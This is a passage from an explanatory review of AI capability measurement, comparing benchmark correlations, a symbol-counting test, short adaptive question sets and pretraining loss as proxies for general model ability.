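Epoch AI warns that some of its correlations are high because the models come from very different years. Its METR time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings are more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. Wide gaps between release years inflate correlations in the same way as gaps between model families.

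Release dates alone predict scores well. Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores, with the lowest figure on a school arithmetic benchmark and the highest on GPQA Diamond. In Zhu's data, release timing and model scale together explained 46% of the variance in economic benchmark scores. A proxy should therefore predict scores better than release date does before counting as a measure of capability.

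Three surveys measured the agreement again after removing the effect of release date or, in one case, model size.

| Survey | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, four benchmarks | Release date | First component's share of variance | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
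| Zhu, one row per model | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

All five figures fall, but a dominant dimension remains in the first four rows, and a moderate average correlation remains in the last. The size of the fall is uncertain. Zhu's fall of 14.9 points narrowly missed the 15-point threshold, but its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the miss means very little. With one row per model, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have met the threshold.

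Whether to adjust for release date depends on how the proxy will be used. Later models have better data and training methods, so the adjustment removes some real improvement, which someone tracking progress over several years would want to keep. That improvement doesn't help a buyer choose between models released in the same month, so the date-adjusted correlations in the right-hand column are a better guide for that purpose. Even these may be too high for choosing among the few best models, because correlations fall further when models are close in ability.

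### Holding general ability constant

Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) report a far steeper drop in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*. They tested 45 open-weight models that take both images and text on 13 tasks using documents in five languages, including transcribing pages, finding names, answering questions about tables, summarizing and translating. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 when they controlled for each model's general ability, measured by its average on the remaining tasks.

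A general factor would produce almost exactly this drop from 0.66 to 0.09, although Gabburo and colleagues conclude that capabilities "do not come together". If all 13 tasks measured one ability equally well and shared nothing else, a raw correlation of 0.66 would imply a partial correlation of about 0.08. It would be slightly above zero because the average of the other eleven tasks measures the ability with a little noise. The 0.09 therefore gives no reason to doubt that one task can indicate general skill with documents. It does show that, on average, one task can't be used to learn about another's specific difficulties once general skill is known.

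The better evidence for separate skills comes from comparing pairs of tasks. After the adjustment, the seven pairs from the same group, such as two kinds of text copying, had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the other 71 pairs. Shuffling the group labels many times rarely produced a difference this large (permutation test, p = 0.009).

Using a single task such as text copying as a proxy can greatly overrate specialized models. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model for turning scanned pages into text, ranked second of the 45 models at copying text, with a score of 81.8, but it scored only 19.7 at finding names, and 33 models beat it overall. Another specialist, dots.ocr, scored 75.6 at copying text and 0.3 at finding names, because it answered every request with a description of the page layout.

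Model family may also partly explain the 0.66. Family accounted for 85% of the variance in average scores, while the number of parameters accounted for 41%. A Qwen model generated most of the questions and reference answers, and Qwen models scored 7.8 points higher than other models of the same size. Their advantage was about three times as large on tasks scored by similarity to a reference answer as on two tasks scored in other ways. If Qwen models scored higher on most tasks partly because they write like the model that made the test, the correlations between tasks would rise without any difference in ability.

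### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the factor grew stronger and then weakened. The full data set covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing, so the comparisons over time use much smaller groups. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven models from April to September 2024, it accounted for 77%. Krakauer's explanation is that developers first improved their models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, and then began to specialize in areas such as code and step-by-step reasoning.

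The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the fall is weak. A share of 92% corresponds to an average correlation of 0.90 between benchmarks, and 77% to an average of 0.71. With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks is compatible with a true correlation as low as 0.46. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Models that score near the maximum have less room to differ, which would weaken the factor even if no developer had specialized.

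A lower figure, 64% for models released after September 2024, is based on even less data, from only four models on four benchmarks. Krakauer describes a second factor in this group, which separates reasoning models from those that rely on knowledge, but acknowledges that four models can't confirm it. In every group large enough for parallel analysis, only one factor passed the test.

If the factor had kept weakening, surveys from 2026 should have found a much smaller share. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75%, and Zhu found 79.4% in July. Neither is a strict test, because both used different benchmarks and pooled models from different dates. A strict test would need the same benchmarks and a few dozen models from each period, but benchmarks rarely stay difficult for long enough.

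### The case against principal components

Kearns has a more basic objection to many of these surveys. They use principal components, which treat all variation in scores as if it reflected capability. If a benchmark requires an unusual answer format, for example, some capable models may lose points for getting it wrong. A factor model has a separate error term for such quirks, whereas principal components include them in the capability estimates. The first component will also follow whatever differs most among the models, even if that is only their size.

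Kearns examined 4,395 open models, ranging from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In a typical analysis, the first component accounted for 76% of the variance in scores. Model size explained 53% of the differences between models on that component, so nearly half of the variation has some other source.

The evidence that the dominant factor is only a stand-in for model size is weaker than it first appears. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. Kearns's preferred model, which included size and converted the scores to a logistic scale, split it into factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. Converting the scores without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale seems to have broken up the factor. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate with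 each other, and those correlations could still reflect a general ability. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

Better predictions would be a stronger argument for the new model. Kearns left out each set of puzzles in turn, fitted both methods to the 80% of AI models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The new model had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for principal components, and did better on 12 of the 19 sets. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one set of puzzles accounts for about 70% of the difference.

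Kearns's point about error still matters for choosing a proxy, since a benchmark's own quirks can increase its weight in the first component, especially when the survey includes few benchmarks. Factor analysis reduces this problem. Haznitrama and colleagues used it and still found one dominant factor, so the main result doesn't depend on using principal components.

### Choosing one benchmark as a proxy

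Surveys are most useful for comparing existing benchmarks. In Epoch AI's analysis, the benchmarks had a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the ECI, but the lowest was 0.46. Even allowing for the overlap between the index and its inputs, a benchmark picked at random will probably rank models much as the index does, though it could do far worse.

GPQA Diamond looks like a good proxy on past data. It had the largest weight in Epoch AI's first component, and in tests by Ho and colleagues it predicted the METR time horizon better than most other benchmarks. But Krakauer's curve for the best GPQA Diamond scores levels off at about 92%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models well. Other benchmarks are likely to have the same problem, because by the time enough models have taken a test for a survey to show that it is a good proxy, the newest models may be close to its maximum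 score.

A plain average is a sensible alternative when several scores are available, because a factor that accounts for most of the common variance isn't necessarily the best single predictor. In Zhu's predictions of economic benchmarks, the average did far better than the first of the three factors alone, which explained only 11% of the variance. General ability was probably spread across all three factors, because Zhu's extraction method allows them to correlate strongly.

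For predicting how future models will perform, why benchmark scores correlate matters more than how strongly they do. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers invest in improving each one because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

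A good proxy should keep working on new models if benchmark scores agree because they reflect a shared underlying ability. If they agree only because developers have improved all the abilities together, the proxy will work only as long as developers keep doing so. A company that put its whole budget into chemistry, for example, could produce a model that was far better at chemistry than its general scores suggested, and scores from earlier models would not predict the gap. Extrapolation can still succeed while developers follow similar methods. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on agent tasks from models weaker than GPT-3.5, using only simpler benchmarks.

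Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data somewhat stronger evidence. It proposes testing this by finding an unusual task that models have not trained on and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Counting repeated symbols is one candidate, provided that developers have not trained their models to do it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the general pattern seem more common than they are.

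## The counting test and what it predicts

Counting repeated symbols requires no knowledge, and developers have little obvious reason to train for it. Dai and Fan gave this task to 205 models and compared the results with 66 public benchmarks, which makes it the most widely tested of the very simple proxies.

### The task and the scan

In every question, Dai and Fan ask the model how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and instruct it to return one integer and nothing else. The model has no tools, so it can't run a program to count. They start with one item, ask once about each length in ascending order, and accept only the exact number.

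They don't take the first error as the limit, because models make isolated slips. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model gave a correct answer at some length beyond its first mistake. (There are more measurements than models because Dai and Fan tested some models both with and without reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before answering.) Instead, they look for the cut that best divides the record into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. For a stretch of $m$ answers, of which a share $q$ is correct, let

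$$F(m,q)=m\,\bigl[q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)\bigr]$$

This is 0 when the answers are all right or all wrong, and it falls further below 0 the more evenly they are mixed. For each possible cut, Dai and Fan add the values for the stretches below and above it. The counting capacity is the length at the cut with the highest sum, provided more than half of the answers are correct below it and fewer than half above it. Suppose a model is right at every length up to 50 except 31, and wrong from 51 to 54. A cut just before the first error would leave 19 correct answers out of 24 above it, so the rule excludes that cut. The best cut is at 50, with 98% correct below and none above. The scan would also end after 54, because it stops once accuracy beyond the cut is clearly under one half, and four straight errors are just enough.

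This scoring gives no credit for a guess that is close but wrong. Even a model that always guessed among the four numbers nearest the correct count would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeming to count reliably up to 49.

Each item takes three characters, so a question about 50 items needs about 150 characters plus the instructions. The whole study used 45,287 questions, or about 150 per measurement. Dai and Fan put the cost of testing the proprietary models at about $200, but that figure may be out of date, because it also appears in their first version, which used only 9,797 questions. Reasoning makes the test more expensive. On questions beyond a model's capacity, the median correct answer used about 2,100 reasoning tokens, and the median response that gave no number used about 6,400.

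### How far models count

The median capacity was 50 items. Claude Opus 4 had the highest, at 627, and the smallest Llama model had the lowest, at 2. Capacity has grown much more slowly than the amount of text models can take in. From models released in 2023 to those released in 2026, the median input limit rose from about 12,000 tokens to a million, while median capacity rose from 35 to 56. The 2023 group has only four models.

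Accuracy falls abruptly but not instantly. In repeated scans, it dropped from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 lengths, about a tenth of the capacity. Wrong answers are often round numbers or off by a round amount. For instance, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors past the boundary were exactly 100 too low.

Reasoning made no difference to the median. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, using token counts to confirm that the setting had taken effect. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7. In 16 of the pairs, the reasoning version ran out of tokens before it failed at counting. When Dai and Fan gave those models four times as many tokens, the median change rose only from 0 to 1.

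This happens even though models can carry out long procedures. Claude Sonnet 5 has a counting capacity of about 90, but it kept an accurate running total through 320 additions and subtractions, the most Dai and Fan tried. Each line of that task was different, so the model could write down which line it had reached, whereas identical items have nothing to tell them apart. In 434 of 697 failed attempts at counting, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning.

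### Repeatability

Ten models took the test five more times near their limits. The standard deviation was 0.7% to 6% of capacity for nine of them and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those scans began at 80% of the known capacity or higher, so they couldn't detect an earlier collapse. Scans that began lower varied more. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, had capacities of 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394. A single scan can differ from others of the same model by 20 to 30%, and Dai and Fan don't interpret differences of that size between models.

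Changing the symbol or the separator can have a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted to 370 when commas separated the letters but only to 42 with section signs (§). Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly changed, going from 351 to 349. The number of tokens explains almost none of these shifts.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the notation, Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator. The model accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity and the notation for 6%. The remaining 18% came from chance and from effects specific to particular pairings of model and notation. The 95% interval for the model's share is wide, from 50% to 88%. Model rankings under two different notations had an average correlation of 0.83, but the correlation was only 0.41 for the least similar pair.

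If every model is tested on the same notation, the 6% of variance due to notation can't change their order. One scan therefore ranks them with a reliability of about 0.81, from 76.6/(76.6 + 17.8). Averaging over four notations would raise this to about 0.95 and still take few resources. The 0.81 applies only to models as varied as these, whose median capacities ran from 12 to 295. Among six open-weight models with medians between 27 and 75, differences between models accounted for only 39% of the variance.

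A model's pattern of errors is distinctive enough to identify it. Dai and Fan tested what one reseller sold under eight Claude names and got nearly identical answers from all of them. The operator later confirmed that a single Claude model was serving all eight.

### Correlations with benchmarks

| Compared with | Rank correlation with counting capacity |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.24 |
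| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.31 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.60 |
| Price per token | 0.60 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.66 |
| Total parameter count | 0.69 |
| WeirdML | 0.80 |
| METR time horizon | 0.83 |
| Balrog | 0.87 |

Counting is a mediocre measure of general capability. Its correlation with the ECI is 0.66 across 103 models, well below the median of 0.90 for ordinary benchmarks in Epoch AI's survey. However, many of those benchmarks, unlike counting, are inputs to the ECI.

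The low figure for SWE-bench Verified is surprising given the high one for the METR time horizon, since both consist largely of software work. But SWE-bench Verified also failed to predict the time horizon in the test by Ho and colleagues, so the weak relation may be due more to that benchmark, or to the models tested on it, than to counting.

The counting test is most strongly related to the METR time horizon, WeirdML and Balrog, but only the relation with the METR time horizon stays strong when the ECI is held constant. Its partial correlation is 0.74 over 24 models, compared with 0.30 for WeirdML and 0.07 for Balrog. If the 0.74 is right, a quick counting test provides information about performance on long software tasks that the ECI, a broad index, does not.

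### How strong is the METR result?

Comparing a test with 66 benchmarks will produce some high correlations by luck. The partial correlation for METR has a p-value of 0.00005, which stays below 0.004 when multiplied by 66 to correct for the number of comparisons. The next-highest partial correlations were 0.51, on ten models, and 0.46, on fifty.

This correction treats the 24 models as independent, although OpenAI made 11 of them and Anthropic 6. Resampling the models gives a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.87 for the partial correlation. More data will arrive slowly because METR doesn't test every release.

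The improvement in prediction is much less certain. When Dai and Fan held out each developer in turn, the ECI alone predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.81, and adding counting capacity raised it to 0.90. When they resampled the models, the gain was 0.06, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.30, so adding counting capacity could plausibly make the predictions worse.

They also found a correlation of 0.81 between counting and time horizon among 13 OpenAI models, so differences between developers can't be the whole explanation. But these models run from a version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, and the later ones are better at nearly everything, so the check also needs to control for the ECI. For the 11 OpenAI models with an ECI, the scores that Dai and Fan list give a partial correlation of only about 0.32, though 11 models are too few to rule out either zero or 0.74.

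Among the six Anthropic models, the ECI ranks the models in the same order as their time horizons, while counting has a correlation of only 0.20 with time horizon. Claude Opus 4 counts slightly further than Claude Opus 4.6, but its time horizon is 100 minutes, compared with 719 minutes for Opus 4.6.

One entry in the data also looks wrong. The model listed as deepseek-chat has a time horizon of 18.5 minutes and an ECI of 146.5, more than nine points above the similar deepseek-chat-v3-0324, which has a longer horizon. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for successive models, so the horizon and the ECI may belong to different models. The entry strengthens the partial correlation because it combines a low capacity and a short horizon with a high ECI. Without it, the partial correlation calculated from the listed scores falls from 0.74 to about 0.63, with a p-value near 0.002, which would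 not be significant after correcting for 66 benchmarks. Dai and Fan report that the partial correlation is still 0.65 without Anthropic's models, but it falls to about 0.27 if deepseek-chat is removed too.

Counting capacity is related to time horizon in these data, but the evidence that this relation goes beyond general capability is weak. Model size could also explain part of it. Total parameter count predicts counting capacity fairly well, but Dai and Fan couldn't control for it because most developers in the METR comparison don't publish their models' parameter counts.

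### Tracking objects instead of counting

If counting measures a broader ability to keep track of a changing situation, it should predict performance on other tasks that need this ability. Dai and Fan fixed their plan for testing this in advance. They placed four colored objects in four locations, listed a series of swaps, and asked where one object ended up. A model's tracking capacity is the number of swaps it can handle before it usually gets the location wrong.

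With reasoning off, the correlation between tracking and counting capacity across 22 models was 0.66, or 0.65 after controlling for the ECI. Most of this correlation comes from differences between developers. It falls to 0.31 without Anthropic's five models, which do well at both tasks, or to 0.24 after subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores. Among OpenAI's models, counting capacity revealed almost nothing about tracking, since they all tracked between four and seven swaps while their counting capacities ranged from 25 to 210.

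Turning reasoning on raised tracking capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, while counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07. Each swap in the tracking test is a separate line that a model can work through in writing. Models usually leave a written record during long software tasks too, so it is puzzling that counting predicts performance on them. Tracking had a correlation of only 0.44 with the METR time horizon, over 14 models, even though it looks more like such work. Dai and Fan suggest, but haven't tested, that a model may have to read and combine its notes in one pass at each step, so its unaided capacity limits how much of them it can use.

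### The split in ARC-AGI-2 scores

The relationship between counting capacity and ARC-AGI-2 scores depends on whether a model was trained before or after the benchmark's release. Models trained before the release vary widely in counting capacity, but nearly all do badly on the benchmark's puzzles. The 29 models trained afterward, from eight developers, score higher, and those that count further tend to do better.

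One explanation is that the older models didn't know the puzzle format, so they scored low whatever their other abilities. Once newer models had learned it, differences in ability could affect the scores. But newer models also differ in many other ways. The partial correlation with the ECI held constant is only 0.29, so general capability accounts for much of the relation.

To measure the skill more directly, Dai and Fan wrote six tasks using rows and grids of digits, similar to those in ARC-AGI-2. In one, the model must imagine replacing every instance of one digit with another, then report how many cells contain the new digit. On average, a model's limit on these tasks rose in proportion to its counting capacity, but individual predictions were typically off by a factor of 4.6. The models' rankings on the six tasks were also much more similar to one another than to their ranking on the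 counting test, so the tasks seem to share a skill that counting only partly measures.

In some recent models, counting capacity fell while ARC-AGI-2 scores rose. Capacity dropped from 622 in Claude Opus 4.6 to 158 in Opus 4.7 and 133 in Opus 4.8. Between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, it dropped from 73 to 54, while the ARC-AGI-2 score more than quadrupled. A developer relying on counting would have rated Opus 4.8 about equal to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model with a capacity of 132. The 0.74 figure doesn't reflect these reversals because METR's leaderboard had no scores for the later Opus models when Dai and Fan made their comparison.

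### What changed after the first version

The first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, from May 2026, covered 126 model variants and used a more lenient scoring rule. Dai and Fan tried 16 random lengths around a central value and treated a model as reliable if its average error was below 5% of that value. Around 1,000 items, a model could therefore pass with an average error of almost 50.

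That rule gave very different capacities from exact scoring. The supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, lists Claude Opus 4 at 2,176 under that rule and 627 under exact scoring, and GPT-5.4 at 608 and 208. Four successive Opus models, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, also appeared to decline steadily from 2,176 to 768, but under exact scoring all four were between 580 and 627. Anyone using counting to track progress would have to keep the scoring rule fixed.

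The first version also claimed that newer models' ARC-AGI-2 scores were "governed by fundamental mechanical limits", whereas the current version says that a split by release date can't establish the cause. The second version, *Language models fail at extended rule following*, concluded that reliable agents would require fundamentally new architectures. Dai and Fan now call explicit recurrence or external memory one route to a larger capacity, and say they haven't shown that counting ability is necessary or sufficient for work as an agent.

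Another early claim was that counting and complex problem-solving draw on the same limited resource. In the original experiment, GPT-5.4 mini made larger counting errors when it also had to answer a reasoning or coding question. Later experiments with two other models gave less consistent results. In single scans, applying a rule to a row of digits while counting seemed to cut capacity to 64% of normal in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 72% in Claude Sonnet 5. When Dai and Fan repeated each scan five times, capacity averaged 108% and 92% of normal. But Claude Sonnet 5's capacity did fall by a third in all five scans when it also had to follow a chain of linked words.

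## A short mixed test compared with a single task

A fixed number of questions should measure general ability better when they come from many tasks, because averaging over tasks cancels much of what is specific to each. Suppose 16 tasks each have a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, and models' true success rates on each task average 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. In the one-factor model, the score on 160 questions from one task would correlate 0.77 with general ability, while the score on ten questions from each of the 16 tasks would correlate 0.94. With only 16 questions in total, the correlations would be 0.62 and 0.69, a much smaller gap, because chance has a large effect on both scores. A very small mixed test therefore needs well-chosen questions to be much better than a single-task test of the same length.

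### How to build one

The usual method starts with a record of which questions past models answered correctly. A program then fits a logistic curve to each question, as Epoch AI does for whole benchmarks. Each question gets a difficulty and a slope, which psychologists call its discrimination, and each model gets an ability $\theta$.

The next step is to choose the questions that reveal most about a new model. If a question has slope $\alpha$ and the model has a probability $p$ of answering it correctly, its information is

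$$I(\theta)=\alpha^2\,p(1-p)$$

A question with a slope of 2 has an information of 1 if the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and 0.36 if that chance is 90%. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen questions with an information of 1 each would give a standard error of 0.25, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

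The new model then answers the questions, and the program estimates its ability from its answers and the range of abilities among past models. An adaptive test updates this estimate after every answer, so a strong model soon gets harder questions.

Finally, the program predicts the model's score on a full benchmark by averaging its chances of answering each question correctly. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 0 and half 1.5, all with a slope of 2. A model with an ability of 0.5 should score 43%, and one with an ability of 0.75 should score 50%. An error of 0.25 in the ability estimate therefore changes the prediction by about seven percentage points.

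*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) is an early large example. It reduced six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for open models, from 28,632 questions to 739, using results from more than 5,000 models. Kipnis and colleagues first dropped questions that nearly every model got right or that hardly correlated with the total score. For each benchmark, they then kept the best of 10,000 random samples of 350 questions, fitted the curves, and picked the most informative questions at different levels of ability.

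The 739 questions reproduced the six benchmarks' average score with a typical error of 0.8 points and their individual scores with an error of 1.5. The error on individual scores had been 1.9 when each prediction used an ability estimate from only the benchmark being predicted, instead of estimates from all six. But the best random selection of the same size had an error of 0.9 on the average, so the careful selection added little. The check on accuracy was also easy, because Kipnis and colleagues held out a random tenth of the models. Most models on that leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models, so the held-out models were closely related to some of the others.

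### Predicting tasks a model has not taken

Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores on other tasks, which is harder. Their data cover 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their program could test each new model on questions from 16 tasks and had to predict its scores on 112 others. It described each model by a general ability and a few more specific ones, and at each step it selected the question with the largest expected reduction in the uncertainty of its predictions.

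The average error was below 7 points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128. Some of that error is sampling noise in the scores being predicted. Krumdick and colleagues compared each prediction with the model's score on 128 held-out questions, so even a prediction equal to the model's true success rate would be off by about 3 points on average.

The study also varied the number of tasks that supplied the questions. For a fixed number of questions, using more tasks generally improved the predictions, even though each task contributed fewer questions. This is the most direct evidence that a short test predicts better when its questions come from more tasks.

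When the program divided each question's expected benefit by the tokens it usually takes, the test needed 22,000 tokens to reach a 7% error, down from 141,000. Picking the questions that take the fewest tokens worked far worse, because many of them provide little information. The token totals may cover all ten test models in a trial, since 141,000 tokens over 16 questions would be almost 9,000 per question, far more than most of these tasks need.

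The 112 tasks were new only to the model under test. The other 55 models had already answered every question in them, so the method can't predict scores on a benchmark that nobody has run. Krumdick and colleagues also left out reasoning models, apart from a small check on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that found no marked loss of accuracy, and most of their questions are short and have clear answers. They split the models at random, although 17 of the 65 belong to the Qwen family. The hardest model to predict was a version of Qwen2 specialized in mathematics.

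### Stronger and newer models

Methods that estimate a benchmark score from a few of its questions look more accurate when tested on a random split of models than they would be on a newly released model. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. In one test, they split the models at random. In the other, they fitted each method on the weaker half of the models and applied it to the top 30%. The table gives average errors in points for four of the methods.

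| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Ability model with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random questions with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression uses past models' results to convert answers on the 50 questions into an estimated full score. It was very accurate for models similar to those past models but very inaccurate for stronger ones. Asking four times as many questions barely helped, so most of the error came from the conversion rather than chance. The ability model's accuracy fell much less on stronger models, but it no longer beat a plain average. The method in the last row remained reliable because it uses past results only to correct for a sample that happens to be easier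 or harder than the rest of the benchmark.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on stronger models, a plain random sample of 100 questions gave an average error of 3.1 points, lower than any method with 50 questions. They say that a random sample with twice as many questions also beats every other method when the models are similar, but there regression on 50 questions had a lower average error (2.9 points) than 100 random questions (3.3). A developer testing a model that may be the strongest yet would do better to ask more questions than to rely on a clever selection. However, a random sample of one benchmark's questions estimates only the score on that benchmark.

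Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used whole benchmarks instead of single questions. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and wrote a program to fill in missing scores. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, they gave the program only the data on earlier models, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and had it predict the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

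The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the revealed scores count as predictions with no error. Models in this data set have 31 scores on average, so with ten revealed, about a third of the errors are zero. If the errors follow a bell curve, the median error on the hidden scores would be roughly 9.5 points with one benchmark revealed, 6 with five and 5 with ten. Five benchmarks are still clearly better than one, but ten are only slightly better than five.

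When predicting a model's scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed every other model from the same developer. The error did not change significantly at their threshold of p < 0.01, although one of two measures came close (p = 0.011). The error did increase when they removed the models with the most similar scores, regardless of developer. It also increased when they predicted the newest models by training on the oldest third instead of the middle third. A model with an unusual mix of strengths is therefore harder to predict than one from an unfamiliar developer.

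With several scores, the program can estimate how reliable each prediction is. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions estimated to be most reliable, compared with 4.6 overall, so a developer could run only the benchmarks with doubtful predictions. Running whole benchmarks is still not cheap, because even the low-cost set of five that Zeng and Papailiopoulos recommend includes MMLU-Pro, which has more than 11,000 questions.

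### Choosing questions without past results

Two other methods don't need a large record of past results. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to rate how much each question demands of 16 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning and social science. It then groups questions with similar demands and tests the new model on one from each group, giving more weight to larger groups. It combines the resulting score with an estimate of how the model's success falls as each demand rises. Rating a question on all 16 demands costs about an eighteenth as much as running 300 models on it. A cheaper version, which uses a small network trained to imitate the ratings, processed all 28,659 questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

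Bean and colleagues tested their method on the 95 newest of 395 models. With 143 questions, it predicted the full score with an average error of 2.9 points, which they report as 63% better than random selection. Random selection would then have an error of about 8 points, which is surprisingly high and may be because the random samples drew too heavily on the largest of the six benchmarks. A fair random sample of 143 questions should have an average error of about 3.3 points for a model that gets 60% right, so the method's advantage over a fair sample would be small.

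In another test, the older methods were fitted on 205 models based on Llama and tested on 123 models from other families. With 2% of the questions, the error was 1.6 points for a method based on past results and 1.9 for Scales++. Neither failed on unfamiliar families, but a fair random sample of the same size would also have an error of about 1.6 points.

In *BENTO*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose whole tasks that could represent others. They worked mainly with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. To measure how closely two subjects are related, they showed Llama-2-13B a few solved examples from one and tested it on the other. A subject is a good representative if its examples help with many others. They then picked three subjects so that each of the 57 was as similar as possible to at least one of the three, and used their average score to estimate the score on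 all 57.

Over 14 models, this estimate differed from the full MMLU score by 1.1 points on average and 3.8 at most. When a chatbot suggested three subjects from their names alone, the errors were as large as 9 points. *BENTO*'s method needs results from only one model, but it assumes that the chosen tasks are about as difficult as the rest. This assumption is more plausible for school and professional subjects in one format than for a mixture of coding, mathematics and agent tasks, and *BENTO* doesn't show that three tasks could represent such a mixture.

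### Where a single task still wins

A mixed test generally gives better predictions, but a single task such as counting is better when questions may have leaked into a model's training data, because a program can write new counting questions for every test. Most mixed tests reuse public questions. A short one is especially vulnerable, because memorizing the answers to two of its 16 questions could raise a model's score by 12.5 points. A large question pool and adaptive selection make it harder to benefit from memorization, but Krumdick and colleagues found that their program strongly favored a few tasks, such as SQuAD, a public reading test.

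Counting also needs no calibration set, so even the first model tested gets a meaningful score. The ability model needs many other models' answers to estimate how difficult a question is. Counting loses this advantage when the aim is to predict a benchmark score, because either kind of test then needs a conversion curve fitted on past models.

A mixed test has a ceiling set by its hardest questions. If a model answers all of them correctly, the test shows only that its ability is high, and the estimate then depends on what the program assumed about the range of abilities. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) measures how much room a question has left by how steeply the chance of a correct answer still rises with ability at the level of the best model so far. The counting test can always use a longer string, but that doesn't help if stronger models no longer count further than weaker ones, as happened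 with the later Claude Opus models.

A counting test can use more tokens than a short mixed test. A full scan of strings from 1 to 60 symbols long contains 1,830 symbols. At two tokens per symbol, plus instructions, it would use about 3,000 tokens by Krumdick and colleagues' measure, which gives input tokens half weight. The total grows with the square of the maximum length, so a scan up to 600 symbols would use about 180,000 tokens, far more than the 22,000 of their mixed test with the lowest token count, unless the tester skips the short strings.

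## Pretraining loss as a single measure of capability

To measure pretraining loss, a developer only has to run held-out text through the base model once, whereas counting tests and short mixed tests need questions with known answers. Developers rarely disclose their results, but in November and December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published several years of theirs. The two companies disagreed about whether developers should use pretraining loss to set limits on new models.

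### Calculating log-perplexity

OpenAI reports its results as log-perplexity, which is another name for pretraining loss. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to token $x_i$ after reading all the tokens before it. Perplexity itself is $e^L$.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", then gives "like" 20% and "chocolate" 2%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, and their average, 2.84, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is 17, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens at each step. If it had given "chocolate" 4%, the log-perplexity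 would be 2.61.

### Why prediction should require broad ability

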